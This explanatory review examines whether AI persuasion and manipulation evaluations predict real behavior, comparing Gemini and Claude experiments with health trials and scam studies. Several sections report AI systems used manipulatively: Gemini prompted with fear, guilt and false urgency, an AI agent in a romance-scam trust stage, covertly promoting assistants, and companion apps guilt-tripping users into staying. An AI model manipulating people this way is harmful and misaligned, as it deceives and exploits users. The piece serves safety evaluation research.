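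Other research suggests that facts change opinions more easily than actions. Albarracín and colleagues found that interventions aimed at people's knowledge have negligible effects on behavior. For example, giving people information about vaccination hardly changed how many got vaccinated (an odds ratio of 1.04). Similarly, a fact about pig farming may change someone's opinion of it without making her more willing to fill in a form or receive more email. Conner and Norman add that how pleasant people expect an act to be predicts changes in their behavior better than how beneficial they think it is, and facts about an issue mostly concern the benefits.

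Even so, the fact-based conversations raised signing by 16 points, about four-fifths of the average increase from the other strategies.

### Conversion and mobilization

Hackenburg and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that converting unconvinced people differs from mobilizing people who already agree. In their exploratory analyses, attitudes changed mainly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the effect on signing was concentrated among those who had. A further check indicated that the pattern did not arise because supporters' ratings were already too high to rise much.

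Suppose 50 people support a petition and 50 oppose it. Model A persuades 20 opponents to agree with the petition, but only two of them sign. Model B changes nobody's mind, but it gets signatures from 15 supporters who would otherwise never have gotten around to signing. Model B collects many more signatures than model A, despite having a much smaller effect on attitudes.

Most of the health programs also mobilized people who already shared the program's aim. In this respect, the petition experiments are more like the health trials than like an attempt to win over opponents. The petition results also depend on how many people already agree, so the same model might gain far fewer signatures for a cause with few supporters.

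### Costly and lasting acts

The evidence rules out using a single discount to estimate behavior change from attitudes or intentions for every model and act. In the reviews, behavior changed between a third and four-fifths as much as attitudes or intentions did, but in the second petition experiment it changed about three times as much. A large effect on attitudes is a reason to test a model further, but evaluators can't clear a model just because that effect is small. Participants' opinions of the AI are no safer a substitute for measuring behavior. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), personalizing an AI agent changed people's decisions without meaningfully changing how they rated the agent.

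The petition experiments provide little evidence about acts that take much time or money. Signing takes a minute, and the donations were at most a few pounds from a bonus that participants had just received. The weak effect on the clicking task suggests that influence may shrink as an act takes more effort, though that is only one task. Participants were also paid to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that it may be difficult to get people to engage as much with a persuasive AI outside a study.

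Older experiments give some reason to expect smaller effects on difficult behaviors. Webb and Sheeran found, according to Conner and Norman, that changing intentions had less effect on behavior when people had less control over the act, when habit was likely to govern it, and when the follow-up was longer than about 11 weeks. A model that gets many people to sign a petition could therefore be much less effective at helping them quit smoking for six months.

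The petition experiments did not test whether the conversations had lasting effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI conversation raised donations at the time but had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Exercise or medication programs would lose most of their benefit if their effects faded in this way. But a single payment to a fraudster can cause lasting harm even if the victim changes her mind the next day.

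## Evaluations that record what people do after talking to an AI

A developer can test a model's influence by giving volunteers a chance to act, as well as asking what they think. Akbulut and colleagues did this in nine studies of Gemini, covering public policy, finance and health. Readers can calculate the effects in percentage points from the published counts.

### The choices participants faced

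In the public-policy studies, each participant considered one of three national issues, such as whether British police should use live facial recognition in public places. Either Gemini argued for one side, or the participant turned over six cards with arguments for one side. Akbulut and colleagues then asked participants whether they would sign an anonymous petition and whether they would give some of a £3 bonus to a campaign group. The groups were fictitious, and participants could not leave the browser window to look them up.

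The finance studies were presented as a trial of an investment platform. Participants divided an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, talked with Gemini or read cards, and divided it again. They could then ask to see a professional adviser about using the same strategy with their own savings. Participants received an extra £1, which they could keep or stake on the strategy they had chosen. They were told that a replay of past markets would double the stake, return it or halve it.

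In the health studies, participants compared two invented supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, one stronger and one gentler. They could ask to consult a health adviser about their choice, or give up some of their bonus for a three-to-seven-day trial supply.

Gemini had instructions either to use manipulative tactics (the manipulative version) or to pursue its hidden goal without deceiving anyone (the goal-only version).

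### How many people acted

Each group contained between 1,020 and 1,218 people. These are the shares who acted, with the gain for the manipulative version over the cards:

| Action | Cards | Goal-only version | Manipulative version | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a petition | 33.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% | 6.7 (2.9 to 10.6) |
| Donate to a campaign group | 12.1% | 14.6% | 14.7% | 2.6 (−0.1 to 5.3) |
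| See a financial adviser | 17.0% | 19.2% | 19.7% | 2.7 (−0.5 to 6.0) |
| Stake the extra bonus | 52.1% | 59.9% | 62.3% | 10.3 (6.1 to 14.4) |
| See a health adviser | 20.4% | 21.1% | 21.4% | 1.1 (−2.4 to 4.5) |
| Pay for a supplement trial | 9.7% | 9.9% | 11.0% | 1.3 (−1.3 to 3.9) |

After Akbulut and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, only the petition and the stake showed a significant effect, each in both versions. The donation and financial-adviser results are compatible with either no effect or a gain of 5 or 6 points. In the health studies, a gain of more than about 5 points is unlikely.

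In percentage points, the effect on staking the bonus is four times as large as the effect on donating. It looks only about twice as strong in the published odds ratios, 1.52 for staking and 1.25 for donating, because the baselines differ so much.

The figures count everyone who gave up any money, so a participant who donated 10% of her bonus counts the same as one who donated all of it. Staking the bonus was not clearly a mistake, because a £1 stake would pay back £1.17 on average if it were equally likely to be doubled, returned or halved. A conversation that helped people understand the funds could have led more of them to stake money without misleading anyone. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking may have engaged participants more deeply with the technical details than cards did.

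### Beliefs changed more than actions

Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as flipped if a participant began on the opposite side of the scale's midpoint from the model and crossed to the model's side. In finance, 65% of the participants who began on the opposite side flipped after the manipulative version and 35% after the cards. In public policy, the shares were about 49% and 31%. These gaps of 30 and 18 points are much larger than any of the gains in action.

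On the logistic scale, the effect on petition signing in public policy was about two-fifths of the effect on flipping, and the effect on staking in finance was about a third of the effect on flipping. But in the earlier petition experiments, the effect on action was up to three times the effect on attitudes. One likely reason is that those researchers told the model to get signatures, while Gemini's instructions were to win support for a position. Gemini's figures could therefore understate the effect it would have on an action if its instructions named that action.

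The differences between domains are also less informative than they look. By most measures Gemini had its largest effects in finance and its smallest in health, but part of that ranking comes from the cards. Among participants who already leaned toward the favored option, these shares moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale:

| Domain | Cards | Manipulative version | Difference |
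|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 17% | 49% | 32 points |
| Public policy | 47% | 56% | 9 points |
| Health | 58% | 59% | 1 point |

Gemini strengthened more beliefs in health than in any other area, but its measured effect was smallest there. The health cards did almost as well, perhaps because they presented their arguments as reviews from people who had tried the supplements. The investment cards summarized analysts' views.

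The model also seems to have performed poorly in the health conversations. Participants rated the manipulative version's knowledge at 3.3 out of 5 in health, compared with 4.2 in finance and 4.4 in public policy, and they found it more repetitive. The goal-only version did worse than the cards, strengthening 50% of beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safeguards on health topics may have made Gemini keep closely to its instructions. A model with weaker safeguards might do better, so the result is poor evidence that people resist AI influence over their health.

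### What a signature measures

Akbulut and colleagues matched the petition to each participant's final opinion, so someone whom Gemini failed to persuade saw a petition for her own side. Likewise, the donation went to a group that shared her view, the stake went on the funds she chose, and the supplement was the one she preferred.

Suppose Gemini argues for facial recognition with 100 people, while another 100 read cards. In both groups, 50 people end up in favor and 50 against. Among those who read the cards, 30% of each side, or 15 people, sign a petition for their view. The conversation makes people more willing to act on their opinions, so 40% of each side, or 20 people, sign. The overall signing rate is 10 percentage points higher after the conversation, but supporters of facial recognition still have no more signatures than opponents.

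Akbulut and colleagues are inconsistent about which signatures they counted. Their account of the procedure implies that a signature for either side could count, but elsewhere they define the outcome as signing a petition that supports the model's goal, which would exclude signatures from people the model failed to persuade.

Under the stricter definition, changed opinions alone would produce some of the gain. At most 69% of the card group and 77% of the manipulative group ended on the side they had heard argued. If the same proportion of these people signed in each group, the difference in opinions would account for about 4 of the 6.7 points, without anyone becoming more willing to act.

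Under the looser definition, signing a petition measures how ready people are to act on whatever they now believe. That matters less for safety than whether a model can make people do what its operator wants. An evaluator could tell the two apart by reporting signatures for and against the model's goal separately, or by offering everyone the same petition, as the petition experiments did.

### Manipulative tactics and success

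Akbulut and colleagues had a language model check Gemini's replies in the public-policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, and blaming an outside group. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies in the manipulative version and 8.8% in the goal-only version.

The manipulative version used these tactics more than three times as often as the goal-only version, but its share of petition signers was only 1.6 points higher and its share of donors was almost exactly the same. None of the six actions differed significantly between the two versions. The manipulative version had a larger effect on some beliefs. In health, for example, it flipped 55% of opposing preferences, compared with 41% for the goal-only version. But the goal-only version was also told not to deceive anyone, so it is unclear whether the tactics caused the difference.

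Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them where it blamed an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. No tactic was significantly associated with what participants did. These are correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear or guilt when a participant was already resisting.

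The automated judge was right on about 95% of clear examples that experts had labeled, but it agreed with ordinary raters on only 57% of a harder set. Its mistakes on the harder cases could hide a real link between tactics and success, so the results do not show that manipulation is ineffective.

### Differences between countries

In the health and public-policy studies, participants in India were more likely to commit to an action than those in Britain or the United States, but their beliefs strengthened less. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one country may not apply in another.

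That caution is sensible, but these tests compared how often people acted after the conversation, without subtracting how often people acted after reading the cards. If 60% of Indian participants and 40% of British participants would sign whether they read the cards or talked to Gemini, the countries differ by 20 points even though Gemini has no more effect than the cards in either. An evaluator would need the gain over the cards in each country to know whether Gemini influenced Indian participants more.

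### The test of Gemini 3 Pro

Google had already used a smaller study of this kind to assess Gemini 3 Pro before its release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test with 610 participants in Britain. Of these, 421 talked with the model, which could use manipulative tactics, and 189 saw the cards. The behavioral outcomes were willingness to donate and to sign a petition.

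Gemini 3 Pro had a significantly larger effect than the cards on most measures, but not significantly larger than that of the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative tactics more often than the earlier model but was apparently no more effective. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level for manipulation and that the results "did not near alert thresholds".

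The manipulation section does not give a value for those thresholds or specify which outcome they apply to. The cybersecurity section of the same report gives readers a rough idea of where the limits lie. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, which put it above the alert threshold, but none of 13 more realistic ones, which Google DeepMind took as evidence that it was still below the critical level. For manipulation, nobody outside the company can tell whether a model would have to get 10 or 40 more people in every 100 to act before it reached a threshold.

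The study was also too small to show that the two models were equally persuasive. If a third of people sign after reading cards, groups of 421 and 189 can reliably detect only an increase of about 12 points or more. A study of that size would miss a 6.7-point effect, the size found in the later, larger studies, about two times in three. Even with 421 people talking to each model, the study could reliably detect only a difference between them of at least 9 or 10 points. Gemini 3 Pro could therefore have been several points more effective than its predecessor without producing a significant result.

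Google has continued to test for manipulation. The topic takes up about three pages of the Gemini 3 Pro report and about 15 of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which has a separate part on independent testing by outside groups. The company has also released the materials other researchers need to run the same kind of study. King (2026) announced the release in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* and cautioned that behavior in these controlled settings does not necessarily predict behavior in the real world. Google plans to study the influence of audio, video and images, and of models that can take actions themselves.

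### AI and professional fundraisers

Cards are a weak comparison for a model that can answer questions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with professional fundraisers. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

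In the experiment, 2,888 people each exchanged typed messages with a canvasser, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, or with an AI that discussed a neutral topic. Nobody learned whether their partner was human. Claude was instructed to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. After the conversation, which typically lasted 10 minutes, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

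Compared with the neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p (95% interval 1.5p to 11.6p) and Claude raised it by 21.3p (16.6p to 26.0p). Claude raised it by 14.7p more than the canvassers did (11.3p to 18.1p).

Hackenburg and colleagues report this advantage as 14.7 percentage points, measured as the share of the bonus that participants gave. The share of participants who gave anything was 6.0 points higher with Claude than with the canvassers (2.6 to 9.5). The rest of the advantage came from larger gifts, which averaged 12.9p more among those who gave after talking to Claude. Listing 14.7 points beside a quit rate, which is a share of people, would make the effect on the number of people who acted look more than twice as large as it was.

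The contest's format also favored the AI. Professional canvassers usually talk to people in person, but here they had to type. They could not paste in prepared text or start typing while waiting for a reply.

Other experiments in the same paper suggest that the speed and length of the AI's messages matter. When the topic was political opinion, the AI wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Once Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. They did not apply these limits in the donation experiment, so it is unclear how much of Claude's advantage there came from speed and length.

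Even so, the comparison with human persuaders gives evaluators information that the card studies can't. Google judges additional harm against a baseline without generative AI, and that baseline includes human persuaders. If a fraudster could already hire people who were just as effective, a persuasive model would add danger mainly by being cheaper and reaching more people. In this experiment, the model was also more effective per conversation, at least in text.

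### What remained months later

About four and a half months after the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another £1 to keep or donate. Neither Claude's effect nor the canvassers' was still detectable. Claude's advantage over the canvassers had shrunk from 14.7p to 1.4p, with an interval of −2.2p to 5.0p.

The effects on opinions lasted slightly better. In the political experiments, 2,782 people rated their views again, typically 10 months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points on a 100-point scale, so about 14% of it remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, earlier studies had followed people for only one or two months after they talked to an AI.

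In some exercise trials, about half of the early gain in walking remained a year later. But those participants had used a program for weeks or months, whereas the AI's effect usually came from a single 14-minute conversation, so the comparison does not show that an AI's influence fades faster than other influence. Hackenburg and colleagues call for studies of whether repeated conversations can sustain or increase the effects.

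The donation follow-up also differed from a health trial in that it measured a new decision. A smoking trial measures whether people have kept up a change they made months before, despite many chances to abandon it.

### AI experiments beside health trials

The table compares the AI results with typical results from the health trials and includes odds ratios (OR) where the data allow. The Gemini figures are for the manipulative version.

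| Action | Cost to the participant | Comparator | Delay | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI experiments** | | | | |
| Sign a petition (Gemini) | Almost none, anonymous | One-sided cards | None | 33.6% → 40.3%, +6.7 points, OR 1.34 |
| Donate to a campaign group (Gemini) | Part of a £3 bonus | One-sided cards | None | 12.1% → 14.7%, +2.6 points, OR 1.25, not significant |
| Stake a bonus (Gemini) | A possible loss of 50p | One-sided cards | None | 52.1% → 62.3%, +10.3 points, OR 1.52 |
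| Pay for a supplement trial (Gemini) | Part of a bonus | One-sided cards | None | 9.7% → 11.0%, +1.3 points, OR 1.16, not significant |
| Sign a petition by name (petition experiments) | About a minute, plus future emails | Neutral conversation | None | +12.8 and +19.7 points |
| Donate to Save the Children (Claude) | Part of a £1 bonus | Professional canvassers | None | +6.0 points in the share who gave, +14.7p per person |
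| Donate again (Claude) | Part of a new £1 bonus | Professional canvassers | About 4.5 months | +1.4p per person, not significant |
| **Health trials** | | | | |
| Refill a statin prescription (ADHERE-ASCVD) | One refill | Standard reminder | 14 days | 12% → 14.4%, +2.4 points, OR 1.23 |
| Keep a supply of heart medication (Nudge) | Refills for a year | Usual care | 12 months | About +2 points of days covered |
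| Stop smoking (typical text program) | Months without cigarettes | Minimal support | 6 months or more | About 5.5% → 8.5%, +3 points, OR 1.6 |
| Stop smoking (txt2stop) | Months without cigarettes | Occasional texts about the trial | 6 months | 4.9% → 10.7%, +5.8 points, OR 2.3 |
| Stop smoking in pregnancy (MiQuit) | Months without cigarettes | Leaflet | Until late pregnancy | 2.0% → 5.4%, +3.4 points, OR 2.9, not significant |
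| Exercise more (standalone programs) | Regular effort | Mixed | End of program | Roughly 480 steps a day |

Gemini's largest effect on action was a 10.3-percentage-point rise in staking the bonus. This is more than three times the typical percentage-point gain from stop-smoking texts, but slightly smaller as an odds ratio (1.52 against 1.6). Neither comparison reflects that the smokers had to give up cigarettes for months, while the investors risked 50p.

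The statin refill is a closer match for the petition, since both are single, quick acts. Gemini's effect was larger on both scales. Both effects were measured against active comparators, since Gemini's cards already argued for one side and the pharmacy sent its standard reminder. But people refilled their statins in their ordinary lives, after a text or email they could read in seconds, whereas paid volunteers gave Gemini their attention for at least five exchanges.

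## Do the trial results carry over to manipulation?

The health trials suggest a reassuring argument about AI manipulation:

1. Trials have measured how far automated messages change lasting behavior, and the change is usually a few percentage points.
2. A manipulative AI would work through the same channel, which is words on a screen.
3. Trial conditions are at least as favorable as a manipulator's, because participants volunteer, trust the sender and often want to change already.
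4. Manipulation should therefore rarely change behavior more than the trials did.

This argument assumes only that people who want to do harm should find it no easier to influence others than people who want to help, so the trials need not have found the largest possible effect. The trial figure is a cautious bound if manipulators usually face worse conditions than health researchers, because it is then too high. But if they face better conditions, it is too low, and an evaluator who relied on it could overlook a dangerous model.

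### Are the effects always small?

Text messages raise quitting by 3 to 6 percentage points and refill reminders raise adherence by 2 to 5, but in one trial a mailed booklet had a much larger effect. In *Reduction of Inappropriate Benzodiazepine Prescriptions Among Older Adults Through Direct Patient Education*, Tannenbaum, Martin and colleagues (2014) studied 303 Canadians aged 65 or older who had taken benzodiazepines, sedatives that can cause dependence, for an average of 10 years. Patients at 15 of 30 pharmacies, chosen at random, received an eight-page booklet that described the drugs' risks and gave a 21-week schedule for tapering off. Six months later, pharmacy records showed that 27% of these patients had stopped, compared with 5% of those who received usual care. The estimated difference was 23 points, with a confidence interval of 14 to 32.

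The researchers invited participants to a "medication safety study" without mentioning benzodiazepines, so the participants had not signed up to stop taking them. Still, *Use of the EMPOWER brochure to deprescribe sedative-hypnotic drugs in older adults* (Martin and Tannenbaum, 2017) reports that almost half had tried to cut down before.

Humphreys, Hagedorn and colleagues (2026) turned the booklet into a website and tested it on 161 American veterans in *Electronic Intervention for Patient-Managed Benzodiazepine Tapering*. Ten of the 82 people offered the website stopped taking benzodiazepines (12.2%), against two of the 79 who were not (2.5%). The confidence interval for this difference of about 10 percentage points runs from about 2 to 18 points, so the website's effect could be no larger than a typical text program's or nearly as large as the booklet's.

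The booklet probably succeeded partly because it told people something new. Martin and Tannenbaum note that most older people on long-term benzodiazepines are not worried about side effects, mainly because nobody has warned them. Smokers, by contrast, have heard for decades that smoking is dangerous. The small effects in other trials may partly reflect how familiar their messages were, whereas a manipulator can always make up something new.

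Most of the trials also tested prewritten messages, which are probably less persuasive than conversations with current AI models. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a fixed message from AI did. AI also seems able to persuade people more than skilled humans can. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each of 275 human persuaders on political opinions. The best moved people by 9.9 points on a 100-point scale, while AI moved them by an average of 13.9.

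Health coaches built on language models have not clearly outperformed simpler programs, which gives the argument some support, but those coaches used older models. The trial figures are probably too low for current models, and nobody has measured by how much.

### Is the channel the same?

A stop-smoking program sends messages to people who then act elsewhere, while an AI shopping assistant also controls which products the customer sees. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or an AI assistant. They secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the people using the search engine, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those using an assistant that promoted those books.

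That 39-point difference is far larger than any typical effect in the health trials. Labeling the books as sponsored did not significantly reduce it. When the researchers told the assistant to hide its intent, participants detected the promotion less than 10% of the time.

These people already wanted a book, and most probably had no strong reason to refuse the sponsored one. The result therefore doesn't show that an assistant could make people do something they would normally resist. But someone choosing between two pension funds may also see little difference between them, even if one charges much higher fees.

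Fraudsters support what they say with false evidence, and a text program for smokers has nothing comparable to offer. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside romance-scam operations. The scammers build a friendship or romance by text, then send the target to a fake investment platform. The platform displays invented profits and often lets the target withdraw a small amount, which seems to prove that the investment works.

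### Who has the better conditions?

Participants in health programs mostly want the change the program promotes, so the trial figures are too high to use as estimates for acts that people oppose. The petition experiments support this, since the AI gained signatures mainly from people who already agreed with the cause.

But a manipulator can disguise what he wants someone to do. A person who would not knowingly give her savings to a criminal may still want a good return, so the criminal presents the payment as an investment. Deception can therefore produce the willingness that health researchers get by recruiting volunteers.

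Researchers can't invent a diagnosis to frighten a smoker into quitting, so the trials leave out methods that a manipulator could use. The figures may therefore underestimate the effect of manipulation, although the evidence that such methods work better is mixed. In the studies by Akbulut and colleagues, telling Gemini to manipulate people did not significantly increase how many acted.

Lying did not make individual claims more persuasive in the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues either, where accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with changes of opinion. But participants rarely noticed false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied. A manipulator could therefore use false claims wherever true ones don't support the desired act. Lies about who is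 speaking or where money will go may also matter much more than lies about a policy.

The difficulty of the act matters too. Quitting takes months of effort, so trials of it are likely to give figures that are too low for one-off acts such as pressing a button to send money. But effects on one-off acts can also be small. Reminders to refill a statin prescription raised refills by only 2 to 4 points, though they were far briefer than a conversation. None of the studies described so far tested the same model on both a quick act and a lasting change, so we can't tell how much difficulty matters.

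The txt2stop program sent about 250 texts, which is much more contact than a manipulator gets in one short chat, so its result may overestimate the effect of such a chat. It may underestimate the effect of a scammer or companion chatbot that talks with someone every day. Texting smokers more often did not help more of them quit, but scheduled texts don't build the kind of friendship that romance scammers spend weeks developing.

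In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of the effect on opinions remained after a month, so a manipulator who wanted a lasting change would probably have to stay in contact, while one who wanted a payment could stop after receiving it.

Manipulators can also choose their targets. Health researchers report the average effect among everyone they enrolled, but romance scammers abandon people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. Former scam workers told Gressel and colleagues that they had to learn a target's job, family situation, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations. The scam team then decided whether to continue.

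Suppose a scammer could reach 10,000 people, of whom 100 are susceptible. Each susceptible person has a 40% chance of paying, and nobody else would pay. If the scammer pursued everyone, about 40 people would pay, or 0.4%. If screening first narrowed the list to 200 people, including 80 of the susceptible ones, about 32 would pay, or 16%. The effect among the people pursued is 40 times as large, even though the messages are no more persuasive.

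Real scammers have signs they can use to choose targets. DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Reported Fraud Versus Observed Victimization Incidents*, surveyed 934 victims of mass-marketing scams. Loneliness, buying lottery tickets and answering calls from unknown numbers were all associated with more incidents. Each may be a weak sign on its own, but an AI that talks with thousands of people can easily look for many signs at once. The average effect in a health trial is therefore too low to serve as an upper bound on the effect among chosen targets, even if it is accurate for the population they came from.

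### Small averages and concentrated harm

Even an accurate average can hide most of the harm. Suppose 10,000 people talk with each of two chatbots:

- The first persuades 300 people to send $20 each. It moves 3% of people and takes $6,000.
- The second persuades 10 people to send $50,000 each. It moves 0.1% of people and takes $500,000.

By risk difference, the first chatbot is 30 times as influential. The second takes more than 80 times as much money.

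An ordinary experiment would probably not reveal the second chatbot's effect. In a group of 1,000 people, about the size of each group in the Gemini studies, the expected number of victims is one, and there is a 37% chance of seeing none. A single victim would be too few to distinguish the chatbot's influence from chance. The stakes in such experiments are also far too small for a participant to lose $50,000.

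Evaluators can learn more by reporting how the effects are distributed, including the largest changes, and by testing people with known risk factors separately. They could still miss very rare victims, because a trial would need about 30,000 participants to have a 95% chance of including even one person from a group that makes up 1 in 10,000 people.

### A scam payment

In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) measured how older people respond to a realistic scam. They invented a US government agency and used it to contact 644 people, whose average age was 86. Using letters, emails and human telephone callers, they warned the participants of suspicious activity on a file linked to their retirement and health benefits.

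Only 203 people answered a call or phoned the agency. Of these, 106 cooperated without skepticism or gave identifying information, which is 52% of the people reached and 16.4% of everyone targeted. About 12% of everyone targeted gave personal information, and nearly 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

The experiment had no control group, but hardly anyone would give such details to a nonexistent agency without being asked. The 12% is therefore close to a risk difference of 12 percentage points, about twice the effect of txt2stop, and it took only a few contacts with strangers rather than months of support. However, giving information is easier than giving money, and many of the people in the experiment were much older than a typical trial participant.

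The results also suggest that a scam can work better on vulnerable people than on others, while honest advice may not. Among those reached by Yu and colleagues, 15 of the 19 people with dementia (79%) fell into the cooperative group, compared with 91 of the 184 others (49%). By contrast, Martin and Tannenbaum found that the benzodiazepine booklet worked about equally well for people with mild cognitive impairment (32% stopped) and people without it (38% stopped). The comparison is rough because the booklet trial excluded people with dementia.

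Gressel and colleagues tested an AI in the trust-building stage of a romance scam. For a week, 22 volunteers messaged two partners they believed were human. One was a university employee, and the other an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About 46% installed the app the AI suggested, and 18% installed the one the human suggested.

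These percentages represent about ten and four people. The two partners also recommended different apps, and 10 of the 32 people who began the study withdrew. The 95% interval for the AI's success rate is roughly 27% to 65%. Even the lower figure is well above the usual effect of a health program, but installing a free app is a much smaller commitment than investing one's savings.

Victims of real romance scams often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. These losses show how strongly a few people can be influenced, but we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many people the scammers contacted. Humans also still handle the final stage, in which the victim pays. The evidence is too weak to estimate how many people an AI could defraud by itself, but it is enough to reject the 3 to 6 points from smoking trials as an upper bound.

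### A vote

A vote is a one-off act, but many people have strong party loyalties and hear from both sides before voting. An AI could influence an election by changing whom people support or by getting supporters to turn out.

Turnout is the closer match to the health trials. Someone who supports a candidate but may not get around to voting is like a patient who is late with a refill. The few points gained by refill reminders are a reasonable first guess for the effect of a reminder to vote, though a conversation might do more. Researchers could check this guess where public records show who voted.

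Changing someone's choice is different. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes experiments in three countries in which brief chats with AI moved potential voters toward the candidate they liked less. The experiments measured preferences rather than votes. Participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may differ in real campaigns.

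The AI in the contest with human persuaders also changed the minds of many opponents. Among people who initially disagreed with the policy it defended, 48% supported the policy after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person. Most of the average effect later faded, but a campaign can contact people in the last days before an election.

An effect as small as the average in a health trial could still decide a close election. Suppose an AI talks with a tenth of the voters and switches 5% of their votes from one candidate to the other. Only 0.5% of all votes change, but the gap between the candidates changes by 1 percentage point, because one loses each vote and the other gains it. Reaching that many voters may be harder than persuading them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the amount of persuasive content people see varies much more from person to person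 than the effect varies from one piece of content to another.

### Stopping a prescribed drug

The health trials measured almost exactly this act, stopping a medication. The benzodiazepine booklet led more than 20 in every 100 people to stop, so we can't assume that written messages have little effect on whether people take their medication. But the booklet gave sound advice that a doctor could support. In follow-up interviews, 62% of the people who received it said they had discussed stopping with a doctor or pharmacist. If a chatbot told a patient to stop taking a necessary heart drug, a doctor or pharmacist would probably object, unless the chatbot also persuaded her not to ask one.

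The reminder trials are a poor guide for the opposite reason. The reminders were meant to get people to act, while a manipulator who wants a patient to stop taking her medication only needs her not to get more when the packet runs out.

News coverage provides better evidence about discouraging messages. Between October 2013 and March 2014, British media widely covered a dispute over the side effects of statins. Matthews, Herrett and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of statin related media coverage on use of statins*, examined prescription records from before and after the coverage. The odds that a patient would stop taking statins rose by 11% among those who had never had a cardiovascular illness and by 12% among those who had.

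In an average month, about 8% of the first group and 6% of the second did not renew a prescription that had run out, so the increases amount to less than 1 percentage point. Yet Matthews and colleagues estimated that 218,971 additional people across the UK stopped treatment within six months. This would lead to at least 2,173 additional heart attacks, strokes and similar events over ten years if about two-thirds of them restarted within a year, and 6,372 if nobody restarted.

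This was an observational study, so something else may have caused part of the rise. Glaucoma drugs had no similar change, which makes a general shift in prescribing less likely. The rate of stopping returned to the expected level after six months. The coverage was a public debate rather than an attempt to manipulate anyone. Still, it shows that an effect smaller than those of most text programs can cause serious harm when it reaches millions of people.

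### Dependence on a chatbot

Smoking trials measure how hard it is to break a habit, but someone who designs a chatbot to keep people talking wants to strengthen one. Each conversation may make the next more likely, so the difficulty of breaking a habit, which limits a stop-smoking program, could help the manipulator.

For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 200 farewells to each of six popular apps with chatbots designed as friends or partners. Five responded with an emotionally manipulative message 37% of the time on average, while the sixth, designed for well-being, never did.

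The researchers then tested such messages on 1,161 Americans. Each person chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies. Participants could then leave or continue for up to 10 more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app:

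| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterward | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint at something more to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretend to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demand an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complain that the user is leaving early | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Plead that the AI needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

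The hint kept people chatting for an average of 82 seconds longer, a standardized difference of about 1.0, which is seven times the effect of standalone exercise programs. But a minute or so of extra chat matters less than a lasting change in exercise, so comparing the two on a common scale can make a trivial act look like a major one.

People also differed widely around the averages. After the chatbot pretended to grab the user's arm, the average stay was 63 seconds and the standard deviation was 125 seconds, so at least one person must have stayed for more than five minutes.

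De Freitas and colleagues found that curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained much of the additional activity. They also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message, and in about three-quarters the person repeated that they wanted to leave. The most forceful messages made people more inclined to quit the app, which supports the view that pressure is often counterproductive. The hint was the most effective at keeping people in the conversation, and it did not make them more inclined to quit.

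In another experiment, the hint worked about equally well after 5 minutes of chat and after 15. This doesn't support the idea that more contact increases influence, but a 10-minute difference is weak evidence about months of daily companionship, and nobody in these experiments had time to become dependent. Companion apps lose many of their users over time, so lasting dependence is probably not the usual outcome.

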